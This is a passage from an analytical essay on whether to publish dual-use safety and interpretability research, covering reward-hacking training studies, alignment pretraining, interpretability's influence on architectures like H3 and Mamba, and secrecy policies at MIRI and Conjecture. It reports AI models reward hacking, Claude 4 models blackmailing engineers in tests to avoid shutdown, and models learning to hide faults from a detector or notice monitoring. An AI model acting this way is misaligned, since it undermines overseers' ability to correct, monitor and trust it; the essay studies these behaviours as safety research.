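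The group developed patches before it published. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2025) reports that each patched program missed only a few percent of the test cases. According to Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the group accepts that the repair is incomplete and warns against putting some of the data and code in a public repository. Researchers who want the more sensitive data have to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a neutral third party.

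*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed a similar arrangement for AI models in 2021, in which a neutral board would choose who gets early access, so that outside auditors wouldn't fear losing theirs if they reported something unflattering. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which proposed tiers of access based on each tool's risk.

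The protein study fits Shevlane and Dafoe's framework better than their general pessimism about AI. AI created the threat, but the weakness was in software, and a few organisations could repair much of it. Even so, the study was published about two years after Horvitz first became worried. Much of that time went into the research itself, but two years is still far longer than the month Gokaslan mentioned. The study offers little guidance on scams that exploit people's trust, because no small group of companies can fix that weakness.

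Keeping the whole study secret would probably have protected people less than it seems. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of biological design tools had safety measures in 2025, and that eight of the 13 tools rated high-risk in one investigation were open-source. Attackers could therefore get such tools whether or not Horvitz's team published. Defenders learned from the warning what to repair, and the withheld data would mainly have saved attackers some work. Publishing the warning and restricting the data looks right by expected value, though nobody outside the project has measured how much harm this prevented or caused.

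### When AI models learn from the warnings

Companies train language models on public text, which includes safety research about AI systems that deceive people or resist control. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model learns from such text how AI systems are expected to behave and then behaves that way. If they are right, a paper can do harm without anyone misusing it.

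In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a study done at Anthropic in early 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking changes how often the model does it. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. The researchers generated documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often reward hacks, without including any examples, and trained several models on them. The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Documents claiming that Claude never reward hacks lowered the rate to 3.5%.

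One of the other models showed no increase. More realistic further training, of the kind that turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant, almost eliminated the worst behaviour, though smaller effects sometimes remained.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Two of the models trained on added generated documents about AI systems behaving well or badly, which made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one. The generated documents covered situations like those in only some of the scenarios.

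| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the models choose better, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed news and science fiction as well as safety research, so the experiment can't establish how much of the harm comes from researchers. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. In many of the good examples, the AI considers a harmful action and explains why it won't take it.

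The advantage of the good examples lasted through further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that showing a model bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to train away, although bad examples they added only late in training had lasting effects.

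These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. The experiments also used far more text than a single paper would add, even if many people quoted it. The extra documents in the main training stage came to about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or as much text as 375,000 papers of 10,000 words each. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, or about 4,400 such papers.

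Evidence from commercial models is less controlled. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to expectations the models learned from their original training text, most likely from science fiction. The researchers reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about AI behaving admirably. This is good evidence that such text helps, but they didn't test their explanation by removing science fiction from the original training text.

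Other Anthropic researchers found a more direct link to safety papers. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes them as saying that data from earlier alignment papers influenced a model's behaviour in some of their evaluations, but the quoted passage doesn't give the size of the effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises related Anthropic work in which models that learned to cheat on tasks also began to misbehave more widely. Training on documents that separated the idea of cheating from that of being bad eliminated the wider misbehaviour.

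AI companies publish accounts of fraud and other abuse to help defenders, but these reports may also affect later models that learn from them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of a model on matched documents that attributed different motives to AI users. The copy that learned users mostly want to exploit others saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. In a game that involved trusting people with money, it also expected to get less back than did the copy that learned users mostly want to help others.

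A model's beliefs about users shifted even when documents about exploitation made up only 1% of the text in its extra training. Real reports on misuse don't claim that most users are exploitative, though, so their effect is probably weaker. Training on text about misaligned AI produced a different pattern of beliefs and behaviour, so authors can't assume that different kinds of warning have the same effects.

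*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most discussion of how AI might go wrong can stay public, because Hu and colleagues needed a lot of text to get their results, further training reduced the effect, and reassuring text can counteract it. The post recommends keeping a danger private if nobody has discussed it publicly, if only a specialist would recognise it, or if it would be especially horrific.

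Shevlane and Dafoe's questions about defences favour publication here too. They note that when a technology does unintended harm, people can often fix the technology itself. A few AI companies choose what their models learn from, so they could leave out a dangerous paper or add better examples without asking the public to change its habits. A paper on how to monitor a model's reasoning may need this treatment, since Tice and colleagues warn that detailed discussions of such methods could help a model work out when people are watching it. One reader of the forum post proposed showing some posts only to people who log in, which might keep the posts out of training data while still letting other researchers read them.

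## A worked case: publishing research on how neural networks work inside

A language model learns to predict text through training, which adjusts billions of numbers, rather than by following rules that someone wrote. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations a model performs with those numbers. Researchers propose an explanation of a component, then alter it and check whether the model's output changes as they predicted. Induction heads are a well-known result. If a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later contains another "Dr", an induction head matches it to the earlier "Dr" and makes the word that followed, "Okafor", a more likely continuation.

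This kind of knowledge could improve safety because someone who understands a model's computations might find a hidden flaw that no test revealed. It could also advance capabilities, since an engineer who knows what a component does can look for a more efficient way to do it.

### Hobbhahn and Chan's analysis

In April 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether findings in mechanistic interpretability could increase capabilities faster than alignment. They argued that, besides avoiding the drawbacks of secrecy, publishing helps newcomers and small organisations win recognition from employers and funders, and that papers at machine-learning conferences reach people who have never heard of alignment. They concluded that publishing is good unless it advances capabilities more than alignment, which they said is often hard to predict.

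Interpretability research could advance capabilities in several ways. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it perform better, though they knew of no case where it had. A finding might give engineers the idea for a new design, and they knew of two papers whose authors confirmed that the induction-heads research had motivated their work. Tools for inspecting models might speed up ordinary engineering, since someone who can see whether a model has learned a concept can adjust its training sooner.

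Most past advances in AI came from broad insights and trial and error, and owed little to a detailed understanding of networks. Hobbhahn and Chan didn't find this very reassuring, because they expected interpretability to become more dangerous as it became more useful for safety. On that view, it may have done little for capabilities only because it wasn't yet good enough to be very useful for any purpose.

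They thought other harms were less important. Developers might train their models to pass published tests for deception, which would leave the kinds of deception nobody had thought to test for. Exciting results might also draw more people into AI, and future models might read about how researchers inspect them.

On the other hand, if deception is the main danger and people can detect it only by looking inside models, publishing interpretability research could be worthwhile even if it speeds up AI somewhat. Hobbhahn and Chan also thought it might be better for AI to become more efficient through understanding than through scale and trial and error. But they expected engineers to soon modify any well-understood design by trial and error, making it harder to understand again.

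Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few publications to have most of the effect, good or bad, so a researcher's harmless record is almost no evidence that the next paper will be safe. If one paper in 100 does serious harm, a researcher who publishes five papers still has a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of seeing no serious harm. They therefore advised researchers to show potentially dangerous work to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely. They considered basic insights into how networks work the riskiest kind, methods for detecting something inside a model less risky, and further examples of a known mechanism hardly risky at all.

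### The opinions they collected

Richard Ngo would publish almost all mechanistic interpretability research because he thinks its dangers are far down the list of things to worry about. He suspects that objections to publishing are deontological, and he doubts that new deontological rules suit decisions this complex. He says anyone who wants such rules should look first at effective altruists' relationship with AI companies.

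Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also judges by consequences but doesn't try to count them all. He wants a large field that includes academics who are excited about capabilities, and he accepts that this makes doing no harm "an unrealistically high standard". Before publishing, he would ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without helping anyone understand models. He thinks tracing indirect effects, such as someone later building on a basic insight, is too hard and paralyses people. It isn't clear how he separates direct effects from indirect ones, because he gives induction heads as an example of a direct effect, but H3's designers used them in much the way he calls indirect. He also thinks choosing what to research matters more than deciding whether to publish it, since most research that would do harm if published isn't worth doing.

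Stephen Casper comes closest to the harm-avoidance view. He prefers work that is "more robustly good", and says if a project is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it at all, because others may copy or misuse it. But he doesn't think interpretability is especially risky. Many techniques that make networks easier to understand also make them perform worse, and he thinks it may be extra important to publish those.

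Lucius Bushnaq thinks interpretability has done little for capabilities because it is still "really bad". He believes that to detect deception reliably, people would have to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that works about as well as GPT-2. He expects anyone with that much understanding to find massive improvements, because engineers reached the current designs mostly by guesswork. He wants researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they need them.

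Nate Soares makes a similar prediction in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He guesses that the field isn't yet close to dangerous insights and that secrecy would slow its growth. But if the field becomes good enough to make a real difference to safety, he expects it to produce serious capability gains first, so researchers would have to stop publishing before then. He would like them to share results within a closed network. He also thinks it is much more important to stop people publishing work that is openly about capabilities.

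Ngo, Nanda, Bushnaq and Soares all weigh benefits against harms. They disagree mainly about what interpretability will achieve and when, so a researcher could agree with Nanda about a paper published this year and with Soares about a paper published five years from now.

James Payor was more pessimistic than any of them. Commenting on the analysis, he called the research programme that produced induction heads great and said he was glad he had read it, but thought it "was pretty harmful to publish". In his view, improving a network is easier than understanding it, many more people are paid to improve networks, and a fascinating paper attracts them too. He would rather recruit interpretability researchers through workshops with invited guests.

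Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. He argued that because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities, a published finding does far more for interpretability's relative progress. Which of them is right depends on how a paper helps. If it saves each field ten person-years of work, a field of 100 people gains a tenth of a year's work and a field of 10,000 gains a thousandth. But if it makes everyone who reads it 1% faster, both fields speed up by 1%. Payor is then right to worry if faster capabilities research does more harm than equally faster safety research does good. Induction heads seem closer to the first case, because only a few groups that design model architectures appear to have used them.

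### What H3 took from the induction-heads research

Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with every earlier one. A text twice as long therefore requires about four times as many comparisons. A state space model reads the text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. This takes much less computation for long texts, but in 2022 such models were worse than Transformers at language.

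To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) gave small models two tests that the induction-heads research had linked to Transformers' ability to learn from their input. In the induction-head test, the model reads a string of symbols in which a special marker appears once, then again at the end, and has to recall which symbol followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model reads a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and has to answer "2".

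The older state space designs did badly. The researchers found that these designs lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular event and to compare symbols from different parts of the text, so they designed H3 to do both. One part of the H3 layer holds the most recent tokens, another can keep a token for the rest of the text, and the layer makes comparisons by multiplying signals together.

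The next table shows how two-layer models did on the tests and how well 12-layer models of the same types predicted ordinary web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
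| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |

H3 closed most of the gap. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest did better than the Transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. One with 1.3 billion generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer of similar size.

Interpretability research deserves only part of the credit. The speed comes from the way state space models work and from separate engineering, and the associative recall test dates from 2016, before anyone had described induction heads. Gated State Spaces almost completely failed the induction-head test on its own, yet a hybrid that combined it with two attention layers had a perplexity of 19.8. That was 0.8 points better than the Transformer, compared with 1.0 points for the hybrid that used the layer inspired by interpretability. This is one comparison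 between small models, but it suggests that the insight mattered much less once the model included some attention layers.

### Whether such designs mattered later

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* described this type of architecture as unlikely to become the state of the art. Chan replied that people had also credited earlier interpretability work with capability gains, but as far as he knew, none of those gains had lasted as models grew. He didn't conclude that researchers should publish everything. If so few gains last, we can learn little from each case, and a gain that did last could have a very large effect.

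Designers of new architectures continued to use the idea. The conclusion of *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) credits tests from mechanistic interpretability with helping to shape a design that matched Transformers of under a billion parameters and needed much less computation to train. *Mamba* (2023) aimed to match the quality of a Transformer with computation that grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In Mamba, the current input controls what the model stores and discards. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), induction heads directly influenced this feature.

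Companies and research institutes now release models of this kind, usually as hybrids. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 records of model releases from 14 families and found growing use of designs that mix different kinds of layer. *HydraHead* (2026) cites two hybrids released in 2026, Olmo Hybrid and Nemotron 3 Super. Nemotron 3 Super combines Mamba with a Transformer. Chan's claim that no gain had lasted therefore looks weaker than when he made it.

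But these designs haven't replaced attention. Tan and colleagues also compared 11 of the best models that anyone can download, and found that looking up individual earlier tokens still plays a role in them. Their survey can't establish which mechanism makes a model good, and some developers don't disclose their designs. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), state space models and their relatives still have trouble with copying and associative recall, and a small share of attention layers closes much of the gap. So the weakness that the H3 team diagnosed in 2022 remains. The usual remedy is to keep some attention, and engineers could have discovered that remedy by trying it.

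Nobody seems to have estimated how much sooner hybrids arrived because of the induction-heads research. It probably had only a small effect, since a test that already existed shows the same weakness.

### Other gains, and the record on safety

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an August 2025 essay by Christopher Potts, gives more examples of capability gains. Potts writes that a method for explaining image classifiers led to a record-breaking classifier as early as 2013, and that the discovery of register tokens improved Transformers that process images. He also credits interpretability "in a broad sense" with better ways of representing word order, which helped models handle very long texts. But if any careful study of a model's behaviour counts as interpretability, the field gets credit for a large part of AI progress, and a rule against publishing interpretability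 research would cover much of machine learning.

Orgad and colleagues describe a robotics project that traced which training demonstrations helped and which did harm, and achieved record results with 33% of the original data. But they report that most papers citing interpretability research don't credit it with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. In one benchmark, prompting and further training often controlled models better than interpretability methods did.

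There is less evidence of safety benefits. Potts is optimistic about the long run, but in 2025 he could not point to a success. He gave the example of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. People noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by looking inside the model.

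Later that year, Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity as part of a safety audit. Defenders of the research had promised that it would be used this way. Orgad and colleagues count this among the field's practical successes, but they don't say what the audit would have missed without it. Casper and others have also used findings about how models represent concepts to remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. But Orgad and colleagues say that alignment still relies on further training and the choice of data, not on understanding models.

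So far, the benefits to both safety and capabilities look modest, as Hobbhahn and Chan's view would predict. The public record may understate both, however. The designers of H3 had good reason to name their inspiration, but a company that uses interpretability to catch a flaw before release or to improve its own models may never mention it.

Some people in the field see these gains as a goal of the research rather than a side effect. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability to improve performance as well as safety, and they treat the worry about dual use as one of several views about what the research is for. A researcher who publishes to improve safety can expect many of her readers to have other aims.

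### Aiming at safety

One participant in the discussion of H3 argued that researchers could reduce the danger by choosing their questions more carefully. He thought that exploring how models work in general turns up mostly capability gains, because those are easier to find, and that studying how models represent values should help alignment more. His example was activation additions, a way of changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal signals. He considered this the only new alignment method to come out of interpretability, while the capability papers all seemed to draw on Anthropic's exploratory research.

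Chan objected that exploratory researchers are trying to understand models as a whole, so it is unfair to judge them by whether they have solved a particular problem. Another reader doubted that capabilities work gains more from this research just because capabilities are easier to improve. The reader argued that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more makes little difference, but the first workable approach to alignment could be hugely valuable. The reader added that ambitious research is more likely than targeted research to help with problems nobody knew existed.

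The distinction is still useful for a researcher with a finished paper, because she already knows what she has found.

### A fault detector and an insight into architecture

Suppose a researcher has written two papers. One presents a detector that inspects a model's internal activity for signs of a hidden fault. The other explains why a certain type of network forgets information, which helps people understand models but also suggests a better design. With invented figures, publishing would have these effects on catastrophe probability:

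- The detector has a 70% chance of lowering it by 0.004 percentage points and a 5% chance of raising it by 0.002 points, because engineers might use the detector to improve models faster. Otherwise it has no effect.
- The insight has a 50% chance of lowering it by 0.010 points and a 30% chance of raising it by 0.012 points. Otherwise it has no effect.

On average, publishing the detector lowers the probability by 0.0028 − 0.0001 = 0.0027 points, and publishing the insight lowers it by 0.0050 − 0.0036 = 0.0014 points. Someone who judges by expected value would therefore publish both, while the strict harm-avoidance rule forbids both. A researcher who follows a looser rule, either accepting up to a 10% chance of harm or counting harm from her own papers double, would publish the detector and withhold the insight.

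The detector looks less safe if developers can train their models against it, because a model might learn to hide the signs the detector picks up while keeping the fault. Suppose there is a 25% chance of this, replacing the cases where the detector had no effect. Suppose also that it would raise the probability of catastrophe by 0.006 points, because people would trust a test that no longer worked. The expected fall in that probability then shrinks to 0.0012 points.

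| Way of judging | Detector | Detector that developers may train against | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | publish | publish | publish |
| No chance of harm | withhold | withhold | withhold |
| At most a 10% chance of harm | publish | withhold | withhold |
| Harms count double | publish | withhold | withhold |
| No measurable gain in capabilities | publish | publish | publish |

The last row is Dan Hendrycks's rule, which misses the danger in two of the three cases. Training against the detector does harm without making any model more capable. A before-and-after test would not flag the insight, just as it would not have flagged induction heads. To extend the rule to papers with insights like this one, a researcher has to ask what someone designing model architectures could build with them.

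Secrecy would also do more harm to the detector than to the insight. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* pointed out that tools get better because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. He would prefer a world where capabilities were six months further ahead but everyone could easily inspect their models. That isn't obviously a good trade, since six months is far more than anyone has attributed to a single interpretability paper. But a detector can't find faults in models whose developers don't have it, whereas a few colleagues can make some use of an insight in private.

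Whether to publish the insight depends mostly on the 30% chance of a better design. If that chance rises above about 42%, and the chance that the paper helps stays at 50%, publishing raises the probability of catastrophe on average, and the researcher should withhold the insight even when judging by expected value.

The history of H3 suggests a reason to lower the expected harm instead. Architects can find a weakness by testing their models, and can sometimes repair it without knowing its cause. Suppose there is an even chance that they would find the better design without the paper, but that safety researchers would still lack the explanation. The expected harm of publishing then halves to 0.0018 points, while the expected benefit stays at 0.0050. Even a researcher who counts harms double would publish, but one who accepts at most a 10% chance of harm still would not, because that chance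 falls only from 30% to 15%.

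## Delay, selective sharing and other partial releases

A researcher can delay publishing a finding, share it with only some people or leave parts out, instead of publishing all of it or nothing. People who disagree about full publication may agree about one of these options.

### From silence to publicity

A researcher's most cautious option is not to do the work, since a finding that hasn't been made can't leak. If she does the work, she can keep the finding to herself and build on it, tell a few people, share it with a closed group, publish it without the details engineers would find most useful, or publish everything. She can also promote it afterwards with talks, ready-made code and social media posts.

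Choosing who sees an idea can matter more than choosing what to share. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about dangerous knowledge in biology, point out that sharing an idea with one key researcher sometimes achieves almost all the benefit and avoids most of the risk. Authors don't fully control their audience, though. Hobbhahn and Chan note that posts on specialist forums usually have few readers, but that some of Neel Nanda's work spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

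Publishing F in full would, in expectation, reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.008 percentage points (the benefit) and increase it by 0.003 (the harm). The next table gives invented figures for the share of this benefit and harm that each of the other options would produce. The last two columns show the benefit minus the harm, first with both counted equally and then with harms counted triple.

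| Option | Share of benefit | Share of harm | Counted equally | Harms count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't do the work | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep F private and build on it | 5% | 1% | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| Tell a few people | 30% | 2% | 0.0023 | 0.0022 |
| Share it in a closed network | 70% | 10% | 0.0053 | 0.0047 |
| Publish without some details | 90% | 20% | 0.0066 | 0.0054 |
| Publish everything | 100% | 100% | 0.0050 | −0.0010 |
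| Publish and promote | 110% | 150% | 0.0043 | −0.0047 |

If the only options were full publication and silence, someone who judges by expected value would publish F and someone who counts harms triple would not. Given the whole list of options, both would publish F without some of the details. Withholding those details prevents 80% of the harm and loses 10% of the benefit, and by expected value it would be worth doing even if it lost almost 30%. Under the strict harm-avoidance rule, the only permissible option is still not doing the work.

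The two researchers agree because the details help engineers much more than they help safety researchers. That may be true of a tool for inspecting models, whose author can describe the results and withhold the code. It is less likely to be true of an insight into how neural networks work, since the same sentence may help both groups. If leaving out details removed 80% of the benefit as well as 80% of the harm, both researchers would choose the closed network. By expected value, the closed network's advantage over full publication is small, and it disappears if the closed network provides less than about 66% of the benefit.

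### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The land can't be restored after building, so waiting a year keeps both choices open and may bring better information. The value of keeping the choice open until better information arrives is called quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher showed that it exists even for people who are not averse to risk. So someone who looks cautious when she delays an irreversible step can have a good reason to do so even if she judges purely by expected value.

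Suppose a review could show for certain whether F would help or do harm. The researcher would then publish only if F would help, which has an 80% chance, for an expected reduction of 0.8 × 0.010 = 0.008 points. Publishing now gives an expected reduction of 0.005 points, so the review is worth up to 0.003 points, minus any benefit lost to the delay. Someone who follows the strict harm-avoidance rule would also approve of the review, because she would publish only after learning that F was harmless.

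Real reviewers make mistakes. If they catch 70% of harmful findings and wrongly reject 10% of useful ones, following their advice gives

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.010 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.015 = 0.0072 − 0.0009 = 0.0063 points,

so the review is worth 0.0013. The chance that an approved finding does harm falls from 20% to about 8%, which would satisfy someone who accepts at most 10%. But if the reviewers wrongly reject 30% of useful findings, the review is worthless to someone who judges by expected value. Even a rejected finding would then be slightly more beneficial than harmful on average, so she would publish whatever they said.

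Delay also reduces the benefit of publishing. If F loses 5% of its original benefit each month, a perfect review must take less than seven and a half months to be worth the wait. Waiting is a net loss if nobody studies the finding in the meantime, or if publishing it would stop companies from relying on a faulty safety test they use today. If there is a 60% chance that another team will publish F soon anyway, even a perfect review is worth at most 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012 points.

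Some dangers appear only long after any sensible review would have ended. Crawford and colleagues give the smallpox virus genome as an example of information that became dangerous because other technology improved. Scientists published it before anyone could print DNA cheaply. A reviewer at the time could have asked how people might use the genome with future tools, but could hardly have delayed publication until the answer was known.

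Irreversibility alone is a weak reason to wait. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, written by a newcomer to alignment, proposed applying Christiano's three factors to each publication and showing doubtful work to someone more experienced first. One commenter replied that almost any internet comment has irreversible consequences, so a case for caution has to show that the expected harm is large. For example, if F had only a 0.1% chance of doing the same harm, a perfect review would be worth at most 0.000015 points.

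Nanda, commenting on the same post, thought that asking for a review has a downside. He argued that first projects very rarely advance capabilities, and that beginners who worry about doing so become anxious and may leave the field. He said he would publish fewer posts himself if he felt he had to show each one to a senior researcher. The newcomer later agreed with him, and added that trying never to advance capabilities, even slightly or indirectly, had held back his own progress.

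### Holding back what others will publish anyway

Steven Byrnes called silence "a clear win" for some ideas that others are bound to discover, and he argues this at more length in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*. Endgame safety is his name for safety work that people can't do until just before, or even after, somebody builds AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Other safety researchers sometimes ask him how he expects such AI to work, because the answer would help them. He often refuses to answer. He thinks his opinions are either wrong or dangerous to share, since a correct one might bring that AI closer.

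In Byrnes's example, he has Secret Knowledge X, a key ingredient of powerful AI, and a colleague could use it to work out Alignment Idea Y. Byrnes would keep X to himself until somebody else published it, and the colleague could then start on Y. Until then, the colleague has plenty of other useful safety work to do and can plan for several possible versions of X. If a company discovers X first and keeps it secret, its own safety team can develop Y, and the company can go more slowly because its rivals don't have X.

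One objection is that this also delays Y. Whether the delay matters depends on how far X determines when powerful AI arrives. Suppose other people will publish X in six years, and powerful AI will follow four years after X becomes public. Researchers then get four years to work on Y whether Byrnes publishes now or stays silent, but all other safety work gets ten years if he stays silent and only four if he publishes. Byrnes has this case in mind, and he is right about it.

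Now suppose X is useful but not essential, so that publishing it today would bring powerful AI only slightly closer, from ten years away to nine and a half. Staying silent still leaves four years for Y, while publishing leaves nine and a half. If Y takes six years, it will be finished in time only if X is published today. Byrnes himself lists reasons why safety work can take this long, such as the need to persuade sceptics, build tools and train newcomers.

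A researcher therefore shouldn't hold back an idea merely because others will find it. She also needs reason to think that the field needs the idea to reach powerful AI. Such reasons are hard to find, and people tend to overrate their own ideas.

One of Byrnes's readers doubted that later is always better. The reader suggested that if AI systems soon do most research, the share that goes to safety will depend on which companies own the best systems. The reader imagined that about a third might go to safety if AI systems took over research immediately, with three leading companies, but only an eighth if they did so two years later, with eight leading companies. The reader was speculating and called several of the assumptions doubtful.

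Byrnes could also tell the colleague about X in private. He says he might not, because he may not know the person well, the person may want to publish, and keeping secrets can be so messy that he would rather not burden anyone with them.

### MIRI's closed research

MIRI's *2018 Update* describes a "nondisclosed-by-default" rule, under which most results would stay private unless MIRI had a reason to release them, usually a specific expected benefit to safety.

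MIRI was working on what it called deconfusion, which means replacing vague ideas about things like goals and optimisation with precise ones. It thought this could produce two kinds of insight. One kind is like interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value each number in a program could have. This guards against rounding errors but doesn't make the program faster, and MIRI would want to spread an insight like that as widely as possible. The other kind is like probability theory, which researchers relied on to develop machine learning, even though an engineer can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind it would find, so it favoured delaying publication, perhaps for a very long time.

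One of MIRI's reasons for secrecy was to avoid harm: it wanted its influence on the world to be at least neutral. Most of its other reasons were about working faster. Its researchers had noticed that they shied away from promising ideas when they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas were safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where nobody expected to publish anything soon. Secrecy let them explore an idea before worrying about whether to publish it. It also saved them time explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders, who MIRI believed were getting little from them.

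MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. Recruiting, raising money and getting outside criticism would be harder, and other researchers would make slower progress without its insights. It also accepted that releasing results later gives others less time to build on them and makes duplicated work more likely. But on balance it expected to make faster progress. A researcher who wasn't worried about doing harm could accept most of these expected-value reasons.

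Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI on a small team under Nate Soares from September 2022 to September 2023, and later said MIRI had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, a published dialogue, he says that Soares didn't tell the team most of his detailed thinking because it was close to capabilities work. The team also needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the project. Because the project was meant to teach them how Soares thought, team members could rarely tell which of their ideas came from him. They would have had to trace the source of each part before sharing anything, which discouraged them from sharing at all.

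They also heard criticism late. When they talked to Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, Shlegeris pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner.

Kwa later estimated the danger very roughly. He gave a 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking was useful for capabilities. If it was, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading even if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if its members talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a chance of harm between about 2% and 7.5%. He had once been more confident in the methods, and his earlier 45% estimate of usefulness would give about 7% to 22.5%. The team's failure to make much progress was evidence that its secrets weren't very dangerous.

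Soares replied that he could think some of his ideas might speed up AI without being confident that they would work. He also said that the team's members owed their promises of privacy to their colleague Vivek Hebbar, not to Soares, though he conceded that the others might not have understood this. A year into the project, the people keeping the secrets disagreed about whose permission they needed.

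The project's members were also inexperienced and had few concrete questions to work on. A colleague who joined later objected to the tone of Kwa's account. The account is good evidence that secrecy was a nuisance, but weaker evidence that it caused the project to fail.

In 2018 MIRI deliberately left public outreach to others. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that public communication and policy change had become its top priority because it had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. One reader of *I Would Have Solved Alignment* thought MIRI no longer led the discussion of AI safety, partly because it had published so little. MIRI's change in priorities doesn't settle whether its secrecy was a mistake, since researchers who published everything haven't solved alignment either.

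### Labels, defaults and closed networks

Under the *Internal Infohazard Policy* of the AI company Conjecture, staff label every project secret, private or public. They may discuss secret projects only with named individuals and private ones only with certain groups. They may discuss public projects with anyone, but should still use discretion. The company is concerned about information that speeds up the arrival of powerful AI by helping people who show no restraint. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* adds that employees shouldn't volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but should admit it and explain why if someone asks directly.

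The three labels specify who may hear about a project, but the company mostly leaves project leaders and a coordinator to judge how dangerous the project is. Since the company defines the danger entirely in terms of harm, a leader who follows the definition literally could mark a project secret without asking who would benefit from it. Someone who judges by expected value could assign the same labels differently.

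In Hobbhahn and Chan's process, authors show risky work to a few trusted people and publish the rest, which is the opposite of MIRI's default. Defaults matter most for findings that nobody has time to examine, and choosing one means guessing whether publishing those findings would lower or raise risk on average. Suppose an organisation makes 100 findings and can review only 30. The other 70 would stay secret under MIRI's default and be published under Hobbhahn and Chan's. If publishing the average finding lowers risk by 0.005 points, as with F, secrecy gives up 70 × 0.005 = 0.35 points of risk reduction. If it raises risk by 0.005 points, secrecy prevents a 0.35-point increase.

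In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares proposes a network across several organisations, whose members would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. One reader suggested that members sign confidentiality agreements, keep a central list of trustworthy people and organisations, and use a forum off the public internet. Another reader proposed an archive where authors would choose who could see their papers, and those given access would promise not to use the papers for capabilities without permission. The reader who proposed the archive couldn't picture it working, however.

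Soares expects that interpretability will need such secrecy only once it becomes much more successful. Kwa similarly suggested that MIRI work in public until its results became impressive and then go private. A critic objected that by then the public work would already have given a lot away. Kwa answered that researchers don't follow up everything they could in theory deduce, and that the first paper with impressive results is the one to withhold. He is probably right, but a group that suddenly stops publishing gives people a reason to look more closely at its last few papers.

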